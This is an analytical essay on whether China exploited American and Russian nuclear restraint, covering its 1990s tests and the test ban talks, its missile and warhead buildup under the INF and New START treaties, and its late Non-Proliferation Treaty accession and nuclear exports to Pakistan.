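American specialists on the Chinese military thought China was developing smaller, lighter warheads. A missile with a lighter warhead can fly farther, and several small warheads can fit on one missile. Ronald Montaperto, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, told the Los Angeles Times that China had decided in the late 1980s to bring its nuclear force up to international standards and needed new warheads to do it.

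In June 1993, four months before the first test of the moratorium, a small group of American physicists and arms control experts met about 25 Chinese specialists at a nuclear weapons institute in Beijing. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *The Comprehensive Test Ban* (1993) records their discussions. One Chinese participant said that a country can build a few crude fission bombs without testing but needs tests to develop advanced thermonuclear warheads. The Chinese side was also working on insensitive high explosives, which are much less likely to go off in a fire or a crash.

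The Chinese scientists said they needed only a few more tests, but they weren't sure they could finish by 1996. They thought China might stop as early as September of that year if all the nuclear powers promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Their comments show what China's weapons designers wanted before their government had committed to a date, but they were not an official offer.

China may also have had help from espionage. A US House committee later reported that China had stolen information about the W-88, a compact American submarine warhead, in the mid-1980s. The Wisconsin Project writes that American analysts believe China tested a warhead with similar characteristics in the mid-1990s. If so, some of China's gains during the American pause came from earlier American work.

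### A military schedule

Specialists interviewed by the Los Angeles Times agreed that China was hurrying to finish a series of tests before a treaty stopped it. The October 1993 test came less than two weeks after Beijing lost its bid for the 2000 Olympics and just after Clinton had appealed to China at the United Nations, and many people took it as a political gesture. But American intelligence had detected the preparations before Clinton spoke, and one Pentagon official told the newspaper that the test was clearly not political. Douglas Paal, who had handled Asian affairs in Bush's White House, thought Clinton's public appeal guaranteed the test would go ahead. The appeal may have made a delay more embarrassing, but some of Paal's colleagues in the field thought a delay was the most Washington could have hoped for anyway.

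Diplomacy did change the timing of some tests. According to Johnson, the Chinese military had planned a test for early May 1995, mainly because of the weather and other conditions at the site. The date fell during a conference on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and diplomats from the other nuclear powers reportedly persuaded Beijing to wait until the conference was over. The short delay suggests that foreign governments could influence the timing of China's tests more easily than they could prevent them.

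### Washington's threat to resume

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Nuclear Testing by China* (1993), issued on the day of the October 1993 test, expressed deep regret and urged China to join a global moratorium. Clinton also ordered the Department of Energy to prepare to test in 1994. His final decision would depend on how much new tests would improve American weapons, how China and others responded to the appeal for a moratorium, progress in the treaty negotiations, and how American tests would affect efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

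Most of these considerations were reasons not to resume testing. O'Leary had already concluded that the tests were unnecessary, and an American test could have given Russia and France a reason to resume and put the treaty at risk. Clinton extended the moratorium in 1994 and again in 1995, although China was still testing. Beijing could break the condition he had set in July 1993 and still benefit from the American pause. Clinton's threat to resume testing was weak because carrying it out would have hurt the United States more than it helped.

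Public exposure may have worked better. VERTIC, a small British research group, located the October test using publicly available seismic data and satellite images, and published the details within hours. According to Johnson, Beijing first tried to pass the explosion off as an earthquake, then admitted it, and announced its later tests itself.

Johnson also credits the exposure with prompting China's first public commitment to a test ban "no later than 1996". The exposure may have hurried the announcement, but in June Chinese scientists had mentioned September 1996 as a possible end date, so Beijing had probably already been considering a similar commitment.

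### Testing after a promise of restraint

On May 11, 1995, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely and agreed that the nuclear-weapon states should exercise "utmost restraint" on testing until a test ban entered into force. China tested four days later. This broke no explicit rule, but the promise does not appear to have added any restraint. After China's August test, the White House reminded Beijing of the promise in its *Press Secretary Statement on China Nuclear Test*, but this time did not threaten to resume American tests.

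France also returned to testing. President Jacques Chirac announced on June 13, 1995 that it would hold up to eight tests, and it carried out six between September and January to gather enough data to maintain its weapons with computer simulations afterwards. France was an American ally and was not trying to overtake the United States, but it also hurried to finish its program before the ban. A burst of tests before a deadline is therefore poor evidence that a country wants to exploit a rival's pause. The main difference is that France had stopped testing for more than three years before it resumed, while China joined the moratorium only after it finished testing.

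China's neighbors put some pressure on it. Japan suspended the grant part of its aid after the May 1995 test and froze government grants for the rest of the year after the August test. Bates Gill and Evan Medeiros, two scholars of Chinese security policy, cite reports that China then canceled a test planned for the autumn, partly to avoid losing more aid (*Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*). Officials and protesters in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, near the Chinese test site, complained about possible environmental damage.

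The pressure was limited, since most Japanese aid came as cheap loans, which continued. In December 1995, China felt compelled to oppose a United Nations resolution urging an end to testing. After the last French test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing.

### Small explosions

Negotiations on the test ban treaty began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where any member can block an agreement. Chinese diplomats often complained that others were rushing them, and made clear that the deadline of "no later than 1996" also meant no earlier. In mid-1994 China joined France and Britain in opposing the chairman's plan to present a complete draft treaty. Johnson's report *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Acronym Institute, 1996), written during the negotiations, attributes China's delays to its wish to keep testing.

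Some of China's positions were nevertheless stricter than those of the other nuclear powers, which at first wanted to keep very small explosions legal. The table gives the limits they preferred, in TNT equivalent, and the date each accepted a complete ban.

| Country | Largest explosion it wanted to allow | When it accepted zero |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms | August 1995 |
| Britain | 40 to 50 kilograms | September 1995 |
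| Russia | 10 tons | Formally in May 1996 |
| France | 100 to 300 tons | August 1995 |
| China | Officially none for weapons; reportedly about 500 tons if the others insisted on a limit | Official position from the start |

The same interest explains China's two seemingly contradictory positions. The United States had better instruments and computers, so it could learn more from a tiny explosion than China could. China was better off if nobody could hold small tests, or if the limit on their size was high enough for its own scientists to learn something useful.

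By the end of March 1996, China had agreed to drop its proposed ban on any weapons test "which releases nuclear energy". It accepted a more general Australian text, on the common understanding that this also prohibited any nuclear yield. China gave up little at the time, but the change left the treaty without a definition of a nuclear explosion.

### Explosions for peaceful purposes

China's least popular demand was an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers had once hoped to use for large excavations and reaching underground resources. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals could not give up a potentially useful technology forever. The United States and the Soviet Union had both tried such explosions and abandoned them after finding few if any economic benefits.

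The main objection to allowing peaceful nuclear explosions was that the device is essentially the same as a bomb, so weapons laboratories could keep working on new designs and describe the work as civilian. China replied that only the five recognized nuclear powers should conduct such explosions, under strict international monitoring. India, which had called its 1974 nuclear test peaceful, then proposed extending the exception to countries that had already carried out a peaceful explosion. This would have given India, one of China's main rivals, the same right. Pakistan opposed any exception, despite its close relations with China.

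Canada's ambassador told the Conference on Disarmament that the concept of peaceful nuclear explosions had no support there. On June 6, 1996, Sha offered to accept a temporary ban on them, and Canada helped China draft a compromise. Under the compromise, a conference reviewing the test ban treaty may consider allowing peaceful explosions if a member asks. The conference would have to recommend an amendment by consensus, and the members would then have to adopt it by consensus. Any one country could block the exception at either stage, so China had in practice given it up.

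Many delegates had assumed the demand was a bargaining chip. Johnson thinks that, whatever its original purpose, Beijing had invested so much prestige in it by 1996 that it needed a way to back down without embarrassment.

### Inspections and entry into force

Chinese arms control specialist Zou Yunhua wrote *China and the CTBT Negotiations* for Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation. According to the paper, China insisted in the final stage of the test ban talks that the treaty protect against abuse of inspections and that every country capable of testing join before it took effect.

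A council of 51 members would decide whether inspectors could visit a suspicious site. The United States wanted a simple majority, or 26 votes. China feared that the Americans and their allies would outvote it, and wanted two-thirds, or 34. Sha declared that China would not sign if the treaty ignored its concerns. The two countries settled on 30 votes, halfway between their positions. The United States had called the text final, but reopened it to make this change.

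China did worse in the argument over evidence. It wanted inspection requests to rest only on data from the treaty's own monitoring network, because the United States had far better satellites and other means of gathering information. The final text also allows countries to use information they collected themselves, provided they did so in line with international law, which negotiators understood to exclude espionage. China also gave up its demand for monitoring satellites.

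China, along with Russia and Britain, insisted that the treaty not take effect until India, Israel and Pakistan had joined, as well as the five recognized nuclear powers. The final list of 44 states that must ratify it includes all eight. India had already said it would not sign, so the demand helped keep the treaty from taking effect.

That outcome could have suited a government that wanted to keep testing. Sha had said that China would stop once the treaty entered into force, and some negotiators feared that it would keep testing until then. Instead, China announced a moratorium from July 30, 1996, while the delegates were still finishing the text. The United Nations adopted the treaty on September 10 by 158 votes to 3, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty opened for signature two weeks later, and China signed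 it that month.

China also signed the test ban treaty without a no-first-use promise from the other nuclear powers. It had proposed articles containing one in Geneva, and the scientists in Beijing had described such a promise as more important than a test ban. The other nuclear powers opposed including it, and even the developing countries that sympathized did not want to fight for it in this treaty.

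### What it cost to stop at 45 tests

In the China Daily article *US can untie the nuclear knot*, Sha (2014) compared China's 45 tests with 1,032 American ones, a ratio of 1 to 23. The usual American total of 1,054 is higher because it includes tests held jointly with Britain. Sha concluded that Washington had wanted to preserve its overwhelming superiority.

The ratio exaggerates what China gave up. The American tests covered some 90 types of weapon, or about 11 tests per type, according to the Natural Resources Defense Council. At that rate, 45 tests would be enough for four types. One of the American visitors in 1993 suggested that China had tested so little because it had very few types of warhead, and a senior Chinese weapons scientist agreed. However, a country with fewer designs also has less experience to draw on if it wants a new one.

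The unmet goals of China's weapons designers in 1996 are a better guide to what China gave up by ending its tests. Gill and Medeiros report that the military and scientific community had deep reservations about the test ban treaty because it would make it harder to modernize China's weapons. They describe it as the first multilateral agreement in which China accepted a verifiable cap on its own weapons capabilities. The scientists' doubts in 1993 about finishing on time also suggest that stopping was a real sacrifice, though probably a limited one, since Hui Zhang's later research found that China had already completed the warhead designs it is deploying today.

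Zou writes that China signed the treaty because it wanted a peaceful environment for economic growth, wished to keep up with a worldwide trend, and already had an effective force for self-defense. Gill and Medeiros put more weight on China's image. Nearly all developing countries supported the treaty, and Beijing had called for disarmament for decades, so refusing to sign would have been embarrassing.

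In Heilmann (2016), *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang*, Sha says that Beijing had decided in 1995 to support extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty for only 25 years. Sha, who led the delegation in practice, says he got the decision reversed, partly by arguing that China would otherwise oppose the wishes of most developing countries. He may overstate his own role, and the reversal didn't require China to give up any weapons. Still, his account makes it more plausible that the same concern helped overcome military objections to the test ban a year later.

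Sha wrote in 2014 that he firmly believed China would ratify the treaty if the United States did so first. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999 and the United States has still not ratified, so his prediction is untested.

### How the three views fare

The exploitation view is right that China gained ground during the pause. It tested seven times while the United States tested none, and it ignored repeated requests to stop. But there is little evidence that the American halt was the reason. China had decided to develop new warheads in the late 1980s and had increased its testing before the halt. The approaching treaty is also a simpler explanation for its hurry, because France behaved in much the same way. If China had wanted mainly to exploit American restraint, it could have signed the treaty and gone on testing until the treaty entered into force, as some negotiators feared.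 (Whether it later tested in secret is a separate question.)

The reciprocity view fits the test ban treaty's equal terms and China's decision to stop testing before the law required it, but not China's refusal to match the American moratorium for almost four years before July 1996. By the end of 1992 the superpowers had stopped testing and were making large cuts, as China had asked in its 1982 offer. They were still improving their weapons, as Beijing could point out, but this was also true when China stopped testing in 1996. By then, however, the treaty was about to ban tests by everyone, and China had nearly finished its own series.

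The modernization-first view explains the delay best. It also fits an estimate of China's needs made before the decision, a check its supporters often avoid. In June 1993 Chinese scientists said they needed a few more tests and might be able to stop by September 1996. China then held seven tests and stopped two months before that date. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scientists already knew that Congress had chosen September 1996 as its target.

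The date China stopped testing is also a problem for the modernization-first view. If China's engineers alone had set the schedule, they would have had no obvious reason to finish just as the negotiations ended, and their reservations suggest that they hadn't finished. China's own needs probably explain why it would not stop in 1993, but explaining why it stopped in 1996 also requires the treaty's deadline, its equal terms and the embarrassment of being the only country still testing.

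## Missiles and warheads built while Washington and Moscow were bound by treaty

China eventually signed the test ban, but it never joined the treaties that limited American and Russian missiles and warheads. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles. From 2011 until February 2026, New START capped the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia deployed. China built a large force of the kind of missiles the other two had given up, and from about 2020 its nuclear arsenal grew faster than any other country's.

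### A class of missile that two countries gave up

The INF Treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles. Missiles launched from ships, submarines and aircraft remained legal. The treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

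Most of China's missiles were in this range. Admiral Harry Harris, then commander of American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95 percent of the missiles in China's Rocket Force would have violated the treaty if China had been a member. Most of these missiles were conventional.

The DF-26 is the fastest-growing type. Its range of about 4,000 kilometers covers Guam, all of India and large parts of Russia, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Pentagon estimates that China had 18 launchers in 2018, and 300 launchers and 550 missiles in 2025. The DF-26 can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the Bulletin estimates that the whole force has only about 100 nuclear warheads. This mixture is dangerous because American officers who saw a crew preparing a conventional strike on Guam might mistake it for a nuclear one.

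Geography explains much of China's interest in these missiles. They can reach American bases in Japan and Guam, while the United States can strike China from ships and bombers, which the treaty did not limit. China had been planning missiles to hit such bases since 1963, 24 years before Washington and Moscow agreed to give up theirs.

The timing of the DF-26's growth also doesn't suggest that China was exploiting the treaty. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave, so most of the launchers entered service while the treaty was collapsing or after it had ended. China kept adding them once the United States was free to build similar missiles, and the Pentagon's latest estimate is 50 launchers higher than the previous one (Korda, 2026, *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*). But China built much of the older force that Harris described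 while the treaty was in effect and the United States could not respond with ground-launched missiles of its own.

The episode also fits poorly with the reciprocity view. The treaty made China safer by eliminating Soviet missiles in Asia, but China offered no limit in return and stayed out when the United States and Russia invited every country to join in 2007. Joining on the same terms would have required China to scrap nearly all of its own missiles, while Washington and Moscow had already destroyed theirs. Beijing could reasonably call that unfair, but it never proposed a partial limit that would have let it keep more of them.

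### From 240 warheads to 620

New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It did not limit warheads in storage or shorter-range nuclear weapons, so both countries kept thousands more. China's arsenal grew slowly for most of the treaty's first decade and then much faster.

| Date | Estimated Chinese warheads | Average growth per year since the previous estimate |
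|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 240 | |
| 2015 | 260 | 5 |
| 2018 | 280 | 7 |
| March 2023 | 410 | about 26 |
| January 2025 | 600 | about 100 |
| January 2026 | 620 | 20 |

The figures for 2011, 2018 and 2023 come from the Arms Control Association, and the one for 2015 comes from Wu. The last two come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook.

The jump between 2023 and 2025 is less certain than it looks. Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists, who also help write the Bulletin's survey of China's forces, explain there that they can match the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to new missile silos. Without those warheads, the total would be about 460.

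Pentagon estimates reported by Erickson (2025) show China's arsenal tripling after about 2020. Independent estimates show it slightly more than doubling, because they start from a higher figure. For comparison, the United States has around 3,700 warheads and Russia around 4,300, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025).

### The silos and the orbital test

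Since March 2020, China has been building three fields of silos for intercontinental missiles in its northern deserts. The Yumen field has 120 silos, Hami has 110 and Yulin has 90. China is also adding 30 silos in the mountains farther south for its older DF-5 missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that these 350 new silos outnumber Russia's silo-based missiles and equal about three-quarters of the American intercontinental force.

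It isn't clear how many of the silos contain missiles. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 of them, but the Bulletin's researchers found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images. American intelligence reported in 2024 that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not open properly.

Even empty silos can protect a country's missiles if an enemy can't tell which ones are full. To aim two warheads at each of China's 350 new silos, the United States would need 700 warheads, or 45 percent of what New START allowed it to deploy, leaving far fewer to deter Russia. New START made the silos more useful to China because it limited how many warheads the United States could aim at them.

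In July 2021 China tested a *fractional orbital bombardment system*, a weapon that could approach the United States from an unexpected direction. An ordinary intercontinental missile follows a high arc that radars can track and defenses can predict, but this system puts its warhead into a low orbit for part of the journey. In the test, it released a glider that could maneuver on its way down. The flight covered about 40,000 kilometers in more than 100 minutes and ended close to the target. Wu mentions reports of two such tests that summer.

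### How large the arsenal could become

The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China had 620 in January 2026 and would have to add about 76 a year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030, almost four times as many as SIPRI thinks it added in 2025. The Pentagon itself has reported slower production, but Korda finds the projection increasingly plausible. Korda also notes that China would still have several thousand fewer warheads than either the United States or Russia.

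Forecasts beyond 2030 vary more. In 2022 the Pentagon projected 1,500 warheads by 2035, but it has since dropped that figure from its reports. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in March 2025 that China would at least triple its stockpile by 2035. In October 2025, President Trump said China would be "equal" in five years. Schneider (2026) quotes both statements in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*. The Bulletin sees no evidence that the current expansion will lead to parity.

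American forecasts of China's arsenal have been wrong in both directions. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020. Both projections were far too high. In 2020 the Pentagon expected the arsenal to at least double within a decade, but by its later figures the arsenal doubled in about two years.

Plutonium may limit the pace of China's buildup after 2030. The Bulletin estimates that China's existing stock could support about 1,000 warheads, and that a much larger arsenal would require new production. By some estimates, two reactors under construction at Xiapu could yield 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 80 warheads at 4 kilograms each. China says the reactors are civilian, and some experts consider this type a very inefficient way to make plutonium for weapons. But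 China has not reported its civilian plutonium stocks to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017, which makes its claim harder to check.

### What the dates can explain

Four explanations for the build-up are common: China feared American missile defenses and precision weapons, Xi wanted a larger arsenal for political reasons, China was preparing for a conflict over Taiwan, or the limits on its rivals gave it an opportunity. The dates help distinguish between these explanations but can't settle which is right.

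China added only about 40 warheads in New START's first seven years. If the treaty's limits on Washington and Moscow had given China the opportunity to build up, it should have started building faster soon after those limits began.

The timing of the silo construction is also hard to explain as a response to New START. Construction began in March 2020, when the treaty was due to expire in eleven months and the Trump administration had not agreed to extend it. Once it expired, the United States could have put many more warheads from storage back on missiles. A government that wanted to build while its rivals were bound by the treaty would have had reason to start earlier. China may have made the decision earlier, since Hui Zhang believes it came in the reforms of 2015 and 2016, when the treaty still had about five years left. Even so, the limits had existed for years without producing a build-up,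 so something else must have changed.

Fear of American weapons explains many of China's choices. The three silo fields are beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. Orbital weapons can get around missile defenses, and early-warning satellites could give China time to launch before an attack arrived. According to Korda, the Pentagon believes these satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center in three to four minutes.

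The size of the build-up is harder to explain as a response to American missile defenses. Between 2013 and 2017, the United States increased its stock of interceptors for defending its own territory from 30 to 44, mainly because of North Korea. If stopping one warhead took four interceptors, the additional 14 would stop three or four Chinese warheads, and China has added more than 300. Chinese planners may have been preparing for much larger defenses in the future, or they may have worried more about American satellites and precision weapons finding and destroying their missiles on the ground. Trump announced the Golden Dome defense plan in 2025, too late to have started the build-up, but it gives China a reason to continue.

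Tong Zhao argued in 2024 that Xi's political aims mattered more than any detailed military plan. He says Chinese leaders believe that greater nuclear strength will make Washington accept China's rise. Xi personally oversaw the 2015 reforms, so this explanation and fear of American defenses fit Zhang's date equally well. Zhao's explanation also shows why the arsenal might grow well beyond what retaliation requires. But a government that wanted its arsenal to impress others would normally advertise it. China displayed several new nuclear missiles at a parade in September 2025, but it has barely acknowledged the silo fields.

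Taiwan explains some of these weapons better than others. The Pentagon thinks China is probably seeking warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, and that the DF-26 would be a suitable missile to deliver them. China might use such weapons to threaten military targets in a regional war, but it would not need them to retaliate against American cities. The intercontinental missiles could make Washington more afraid that defending Taiwan would lead to escalation, though they would also protect China's ability to retaliate. Russia's nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine may have encouraged China to value its arsenal more, but China had started building the silos before the full-scale invasion in 2022.

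The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists doubts that any single event caused China's decision to build up its arsenal. It lists national prestige and several military reasons, such as surviving a first strike, overcoming missile defenses and keeping up with improvements in the American, Russian and Indian arsenals. The dates weigh most heavily against the idea that New START caused the build-up. They are much less useful for distinguishing between fear of American weapons and Xi's ambitions as causes, because both could have shaped the same decisions in 2015 and 2016.

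China's future conduct could help show whether fear or Xi's political aims are the main reason for the buildup. If it is fear, the arsenal should level off once Chinese planners think enough of it would survive an attack. Xi's political aims could keep it growing well past that point.

Supporters of the reciprocity view need evidence that the threat to China's forces was growing quickly, and American missile defense is only limited evidence of that. The build-up fits the modernization-first view better, but its supporters must still explain why planners who had long accepted a small force came to want such a large one.

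### Invitations and conditions

The United States has repeatedly asked China to join limits on missiles or warheads.

| Date | Invitation | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | The United States and Russia invite all countries to join the INF ban | Does not join |
| 2020 | The Trump administration seeks three-way talks as New START nears its end | Refuses unless the United States comes down to China's level |
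| February 2026 | Washington says a successor to New START must include China | Says it will not join "at this stage" |
| May 2026 | Trump presents a "denuclearization" proposal to Xi in Beijing | Does not mention it in the foreign minister's public statement |
| September 2026 | Trump calls for three-way talks when he meets Xi | Calls joining unfair at a UN meeting the next month |
| November 2026 | Trump raises limits at the Shenzhen summit | Agrees to a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no timetable |

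In June 2020, American negotiators meeting the Russians in Vienna placed Chinese flags in front of empty chairs and published a photograph of them. This was part of the attempt to shame Beijing that Wu considers counterproductive. Fu Cong, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, said the next month that China would gladly join talks if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. Washington was never likely to accept, since the Pentagon's estimate of China's arsenal at the time was only a little over 200 warheads. President Biden extended New START in February 2021 without China.

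As the treaty neared its end, Russian President Vladimir Putin proposed that both sides keep to its main limits for another year. Trump did not accept, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). China's foreign ministry regretted the treaty's expiry and urged Washington to respond constructively to Russia, as reported in The Standard's *China says expiration of US Russia arms treaty regrettable*. But a ministry spokesman called it "neither fair nor reasonable" to ask China to join disarmament talks at this stage, according to The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. So Beijing wanted its two rivals to stay limited while it remained free to build. This fits the exploitation view, but almost any country would prefer that arrangement.

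Trump said after the May summit that he had received a "very positive response" to his proposal. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke instead of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Davenport (2026) explains in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* that this phrase covers politics and trade as well as weapons. Diplomats could not confirm that anyone had delivered a written version of the proposals Yeaw described that spring.

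Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *Trump Advocates Arms Control Talks With China and Russia* (2026) that, according to the White House, Trump again raised three-way talks with Xi in September. American officials told the Wall Street Journal that Washington and Beijing were also quietly discussing China's growing arsenal by then. Officials from all five recognized nuclear powers met in New York in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). France, which chairs the group, had wanted them to discuss topics including a moratorium on producing material for nuclear weapons. None of the five governments has described what came of the meeting.

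Feng thinks Beijing uses the promise of talks to win concessions elsewhere. An arms package for Taiwan worth up to $14 billion was still waiting for Trump's approval in November. But Trump chose some of this delay. In May he said he was holding the package back and called it a "very good negotiating chip" with China. If he wants something from Beijing in return, the delay doesn't show that China won a concession just by talking.

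The Shenzhen summit produced no plan to negotiate cuts, and Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Straits Times reported that Trump told Reuters Xi agreed with the idea of limits.

Trump's remarks suggest that China may have lowered its demands. He said the Chinese had suggested that the United States give up 2,000 of its 3,700 warheads, which would leave it with about 1,700, nearly three times as many as China has. That cut would be much smaller than the one Beijing demanded in 2020, and closer to the halving it asked for in 1982. But the only source is Trump's informal account, and Beijing has not confirmed it. If China repeated the offer in public, other governments could test whether it was serious.

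### Whether China exploited the limits

American officials have a case for calling China's conduct exploitation. China built missiles in a class the United States had given up, and then more than doubled its warheads while American and Russian deployments were capped. If the American stockpile had stayed at 3,700 since 2018, it would have gone from about 13 times the size of China's to 6 times. China could take advantage of the treaties without signing them, because it benefited from their limits on the forces that threatened it but accepted no limits or inspections of its own.

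The case against saying that China exploited its rivals' restraint is that it broke no promise, remained far below them, and would even have met New START's numerical limits. The treaty allowed each country 800 long-range launchers, whether or not they were in use. China has about 640: 550 launchers for intercontinental missiles by the Pentagon's count, 72 launch tubes on its six missile submarines, and about 20 nuclear-capable bombers by the Arms Control Association's count. SIPRI estimates that China may have deployed up to 34 warheads, about 2 percent of the treaty's warhead limit.

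This comparison also weakens one of China's excuses. Beijing says its arsenal is too small for it to join talks, but a small arsenal would make it easier to accept a ceiling well above its current size, because China would have nothing to cut. Its reluctance must come from something else, such as the inspections, the fear of a lower ceiling later or a plan to build much more. The INF Treaty was different because joining it would have required China to give up most of its missile force.

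"Free riding" describes China's conduct better than "exploitation", at least for New START. China benefited from its rivals' restraint and gave up nothing in return, but the dates don't suggest that it sped up its buildup because of that restraint. Evidence that Chinese planners chose the number of silos with the American warhead limit in mind would change this judgment.

Free riding can still destroy an agreement. Kimball (2026) writes in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* that Trump let the treaty's limits lapse partly because he wanted to "do something" about China's nuclear force. Wu warned before the treaty expired that if the United States deployed more warheads, Russia would probably follow. China would then face larger forces than before, partly because of its own build-up.

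## Late entry to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the export of weapons technology

China refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty for 24 years, although joining would not have required it to give up any warheads. The treaty recognizes countries that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and China had done so in 1964. When China joined in 1992, the treaty limited what it could sell much more than what it could build. China's exports are therefore a better test of its restraint than its decision to join.

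### From "nuclear fraud" to membership

In June 1968, shortly before the treaty opened for signature, the official magazine Peking Review (1968) carried a *People's Daily* commentary titled "Nuclear Fraud Jointly Hatched by the United States and the Soviet Union". Beijing saw the treaty as a way for the superpowers to protect their monopoly, because it required other countries to give up the bomb while Washington and Moscow could keep building. China's declared policy in the 1960s was to support the spread of nuclear weapons to break "the hegemony of the superpowers", according to Robert Einhorn's *China and Non-Proliferation* (2003) in The National Interest. Einhorn was assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation under President Clinton.

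A likely reason China refused to join the treaty was its wish to stand with developing countries against both superpowers. Military need does not explain the refusal, since the treaty would not have limited China's arsenal.

Deng Xiaoping's economic reforms eventually drew China toward the treaty, but at first they worsened its export record. A 1983 American intelligence estimate, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that Chinese leaders had realized in 1979 that they could not afford their modernization plans. The leaders told the ministries to sell surpluses abroad. From 1981 China exported nuclear materials without *safeguards*, the international inspections and accounting that check whether such material stays in peaceful use. The estimate concluded that China did so mainly to earn hard currency.

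The reforms also gave China reasons to cooperate. It joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1984 and a year later reached an agreement with the United States on civilian nuclear trade. But Congress would not let the agreement take effect until the president certified that China's nonproliferation policy was good enough.

Medeiros (2001), in *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus*, attributes China's change of mind about the treaty to two developments abroad. The United States and the Soviet Union had begun to limit their arms race, which was especially important in winning over the Chinese military. Developing countries had also come to accept the treaty, as Gallagher argues too. Chinese officials first attended a review conference in 1990, and the following year they announced that China would join. This account supports the reciprocity view, because China agreed to join after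 its rivals had started to do what it had long demanded.

China also had a damaged reputation to repair. The killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989 had left it isolated, and Gill and Medeiros place the accession within the diplomatic campaign that followed. In June 1991 France announced that it would join the treaty, so China faced being the only recognized nuclear power outside it. France completed its accession five months after China did, so its announcement mattered more than its membership. All these pressures arrived within about three years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

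### What membership limited

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on March 9, 1992. It kept its arsenal, and inspections of its civilian reactors were voluntary. Its main new duties were to refrain from helping non-nuclear states acquire nuclear weapons and to require safeguards on the nuclear goods it sold them.

Einhorn writes that China directly supported Pakistan's nuclear weapons program in the 1980s and took part in activities that would have clearly violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty if it had been a member. Kan (2015), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, a report for the US Congress, cites Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment program. Khan said that in 1982 China supplied 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two bombs, and the blueprint of a weapon it had already tested. In return, China got centrifuge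 technology that Khan had acquired in Europe.

Khan had reasons to spread the blame, but other evidence supports the claim about the blueprint. In 2004 American intelligence reportedly found that Khan had sold Libya a Chinese bomb design from the early 1980s. The Arms Control Association says the design was for a 25-kiloton warhead.

The treaty therefore placed a real limit on China, which had to stop helping a close partner against India, a rival to both countries. But China accepted this limit about ten years after the transfers that Khan described, when Pakistan needed such help much less.

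### The ring magnets

In 1995 a Chinese company sold ring magnets, which help support the fast-spinning rotors of centrifuges, to Pakistan's enrichment program. After the sale became public, Washington suspended for more than three months Export-Import Bank loans for American sales to China. On May 11, 1996, China promised not to assist any nuclear facility without safeguards, in Pakistan or anywhere else. *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Kan 1996) reports that the Clinton administration decided against formal sanctions.

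Kan thought that some of China's nuclear transfers to Pakistan and Iran may have violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the magnet transfers did, Washington was using its loans to get China to do what the treaty already required.

China wrote the promise into its export regulations in September 1997. Its help to Pakistan's weapons program seems to have declined, but not at once. The CIA still called China the program's "principal supplier" in the second half of 1996, while the US arms control agency reported only "some contacts" for 1998. The CIA could not rule out further contacts in 2003. In March 2025, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to a company in China for contributing to Pakistan's unsafeguarded nuclear activities.

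China avoided a limit on power reactor exports through its interpretation of the rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which China joined in 2004, bars its members from selling reactors to countries that, like Pakistan, do not place all their nuclear facilities under safeguards. The group's rules exempted existing contracts, and on May 5, 2004, shortly before the group decided on China's membership, China signed a contract for a second reactor at Pakistan's Chashma plant.

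In 2008 China agreed to build a third and fourth reactor at Chashma, then argued that a 2003 agreement already covered them. American officials disagreed and said they would vote against an exception, but China went ahead anyway. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service counted five Chinese reactor projects at the site. The United States accepts only the first two as consistent with the rules.

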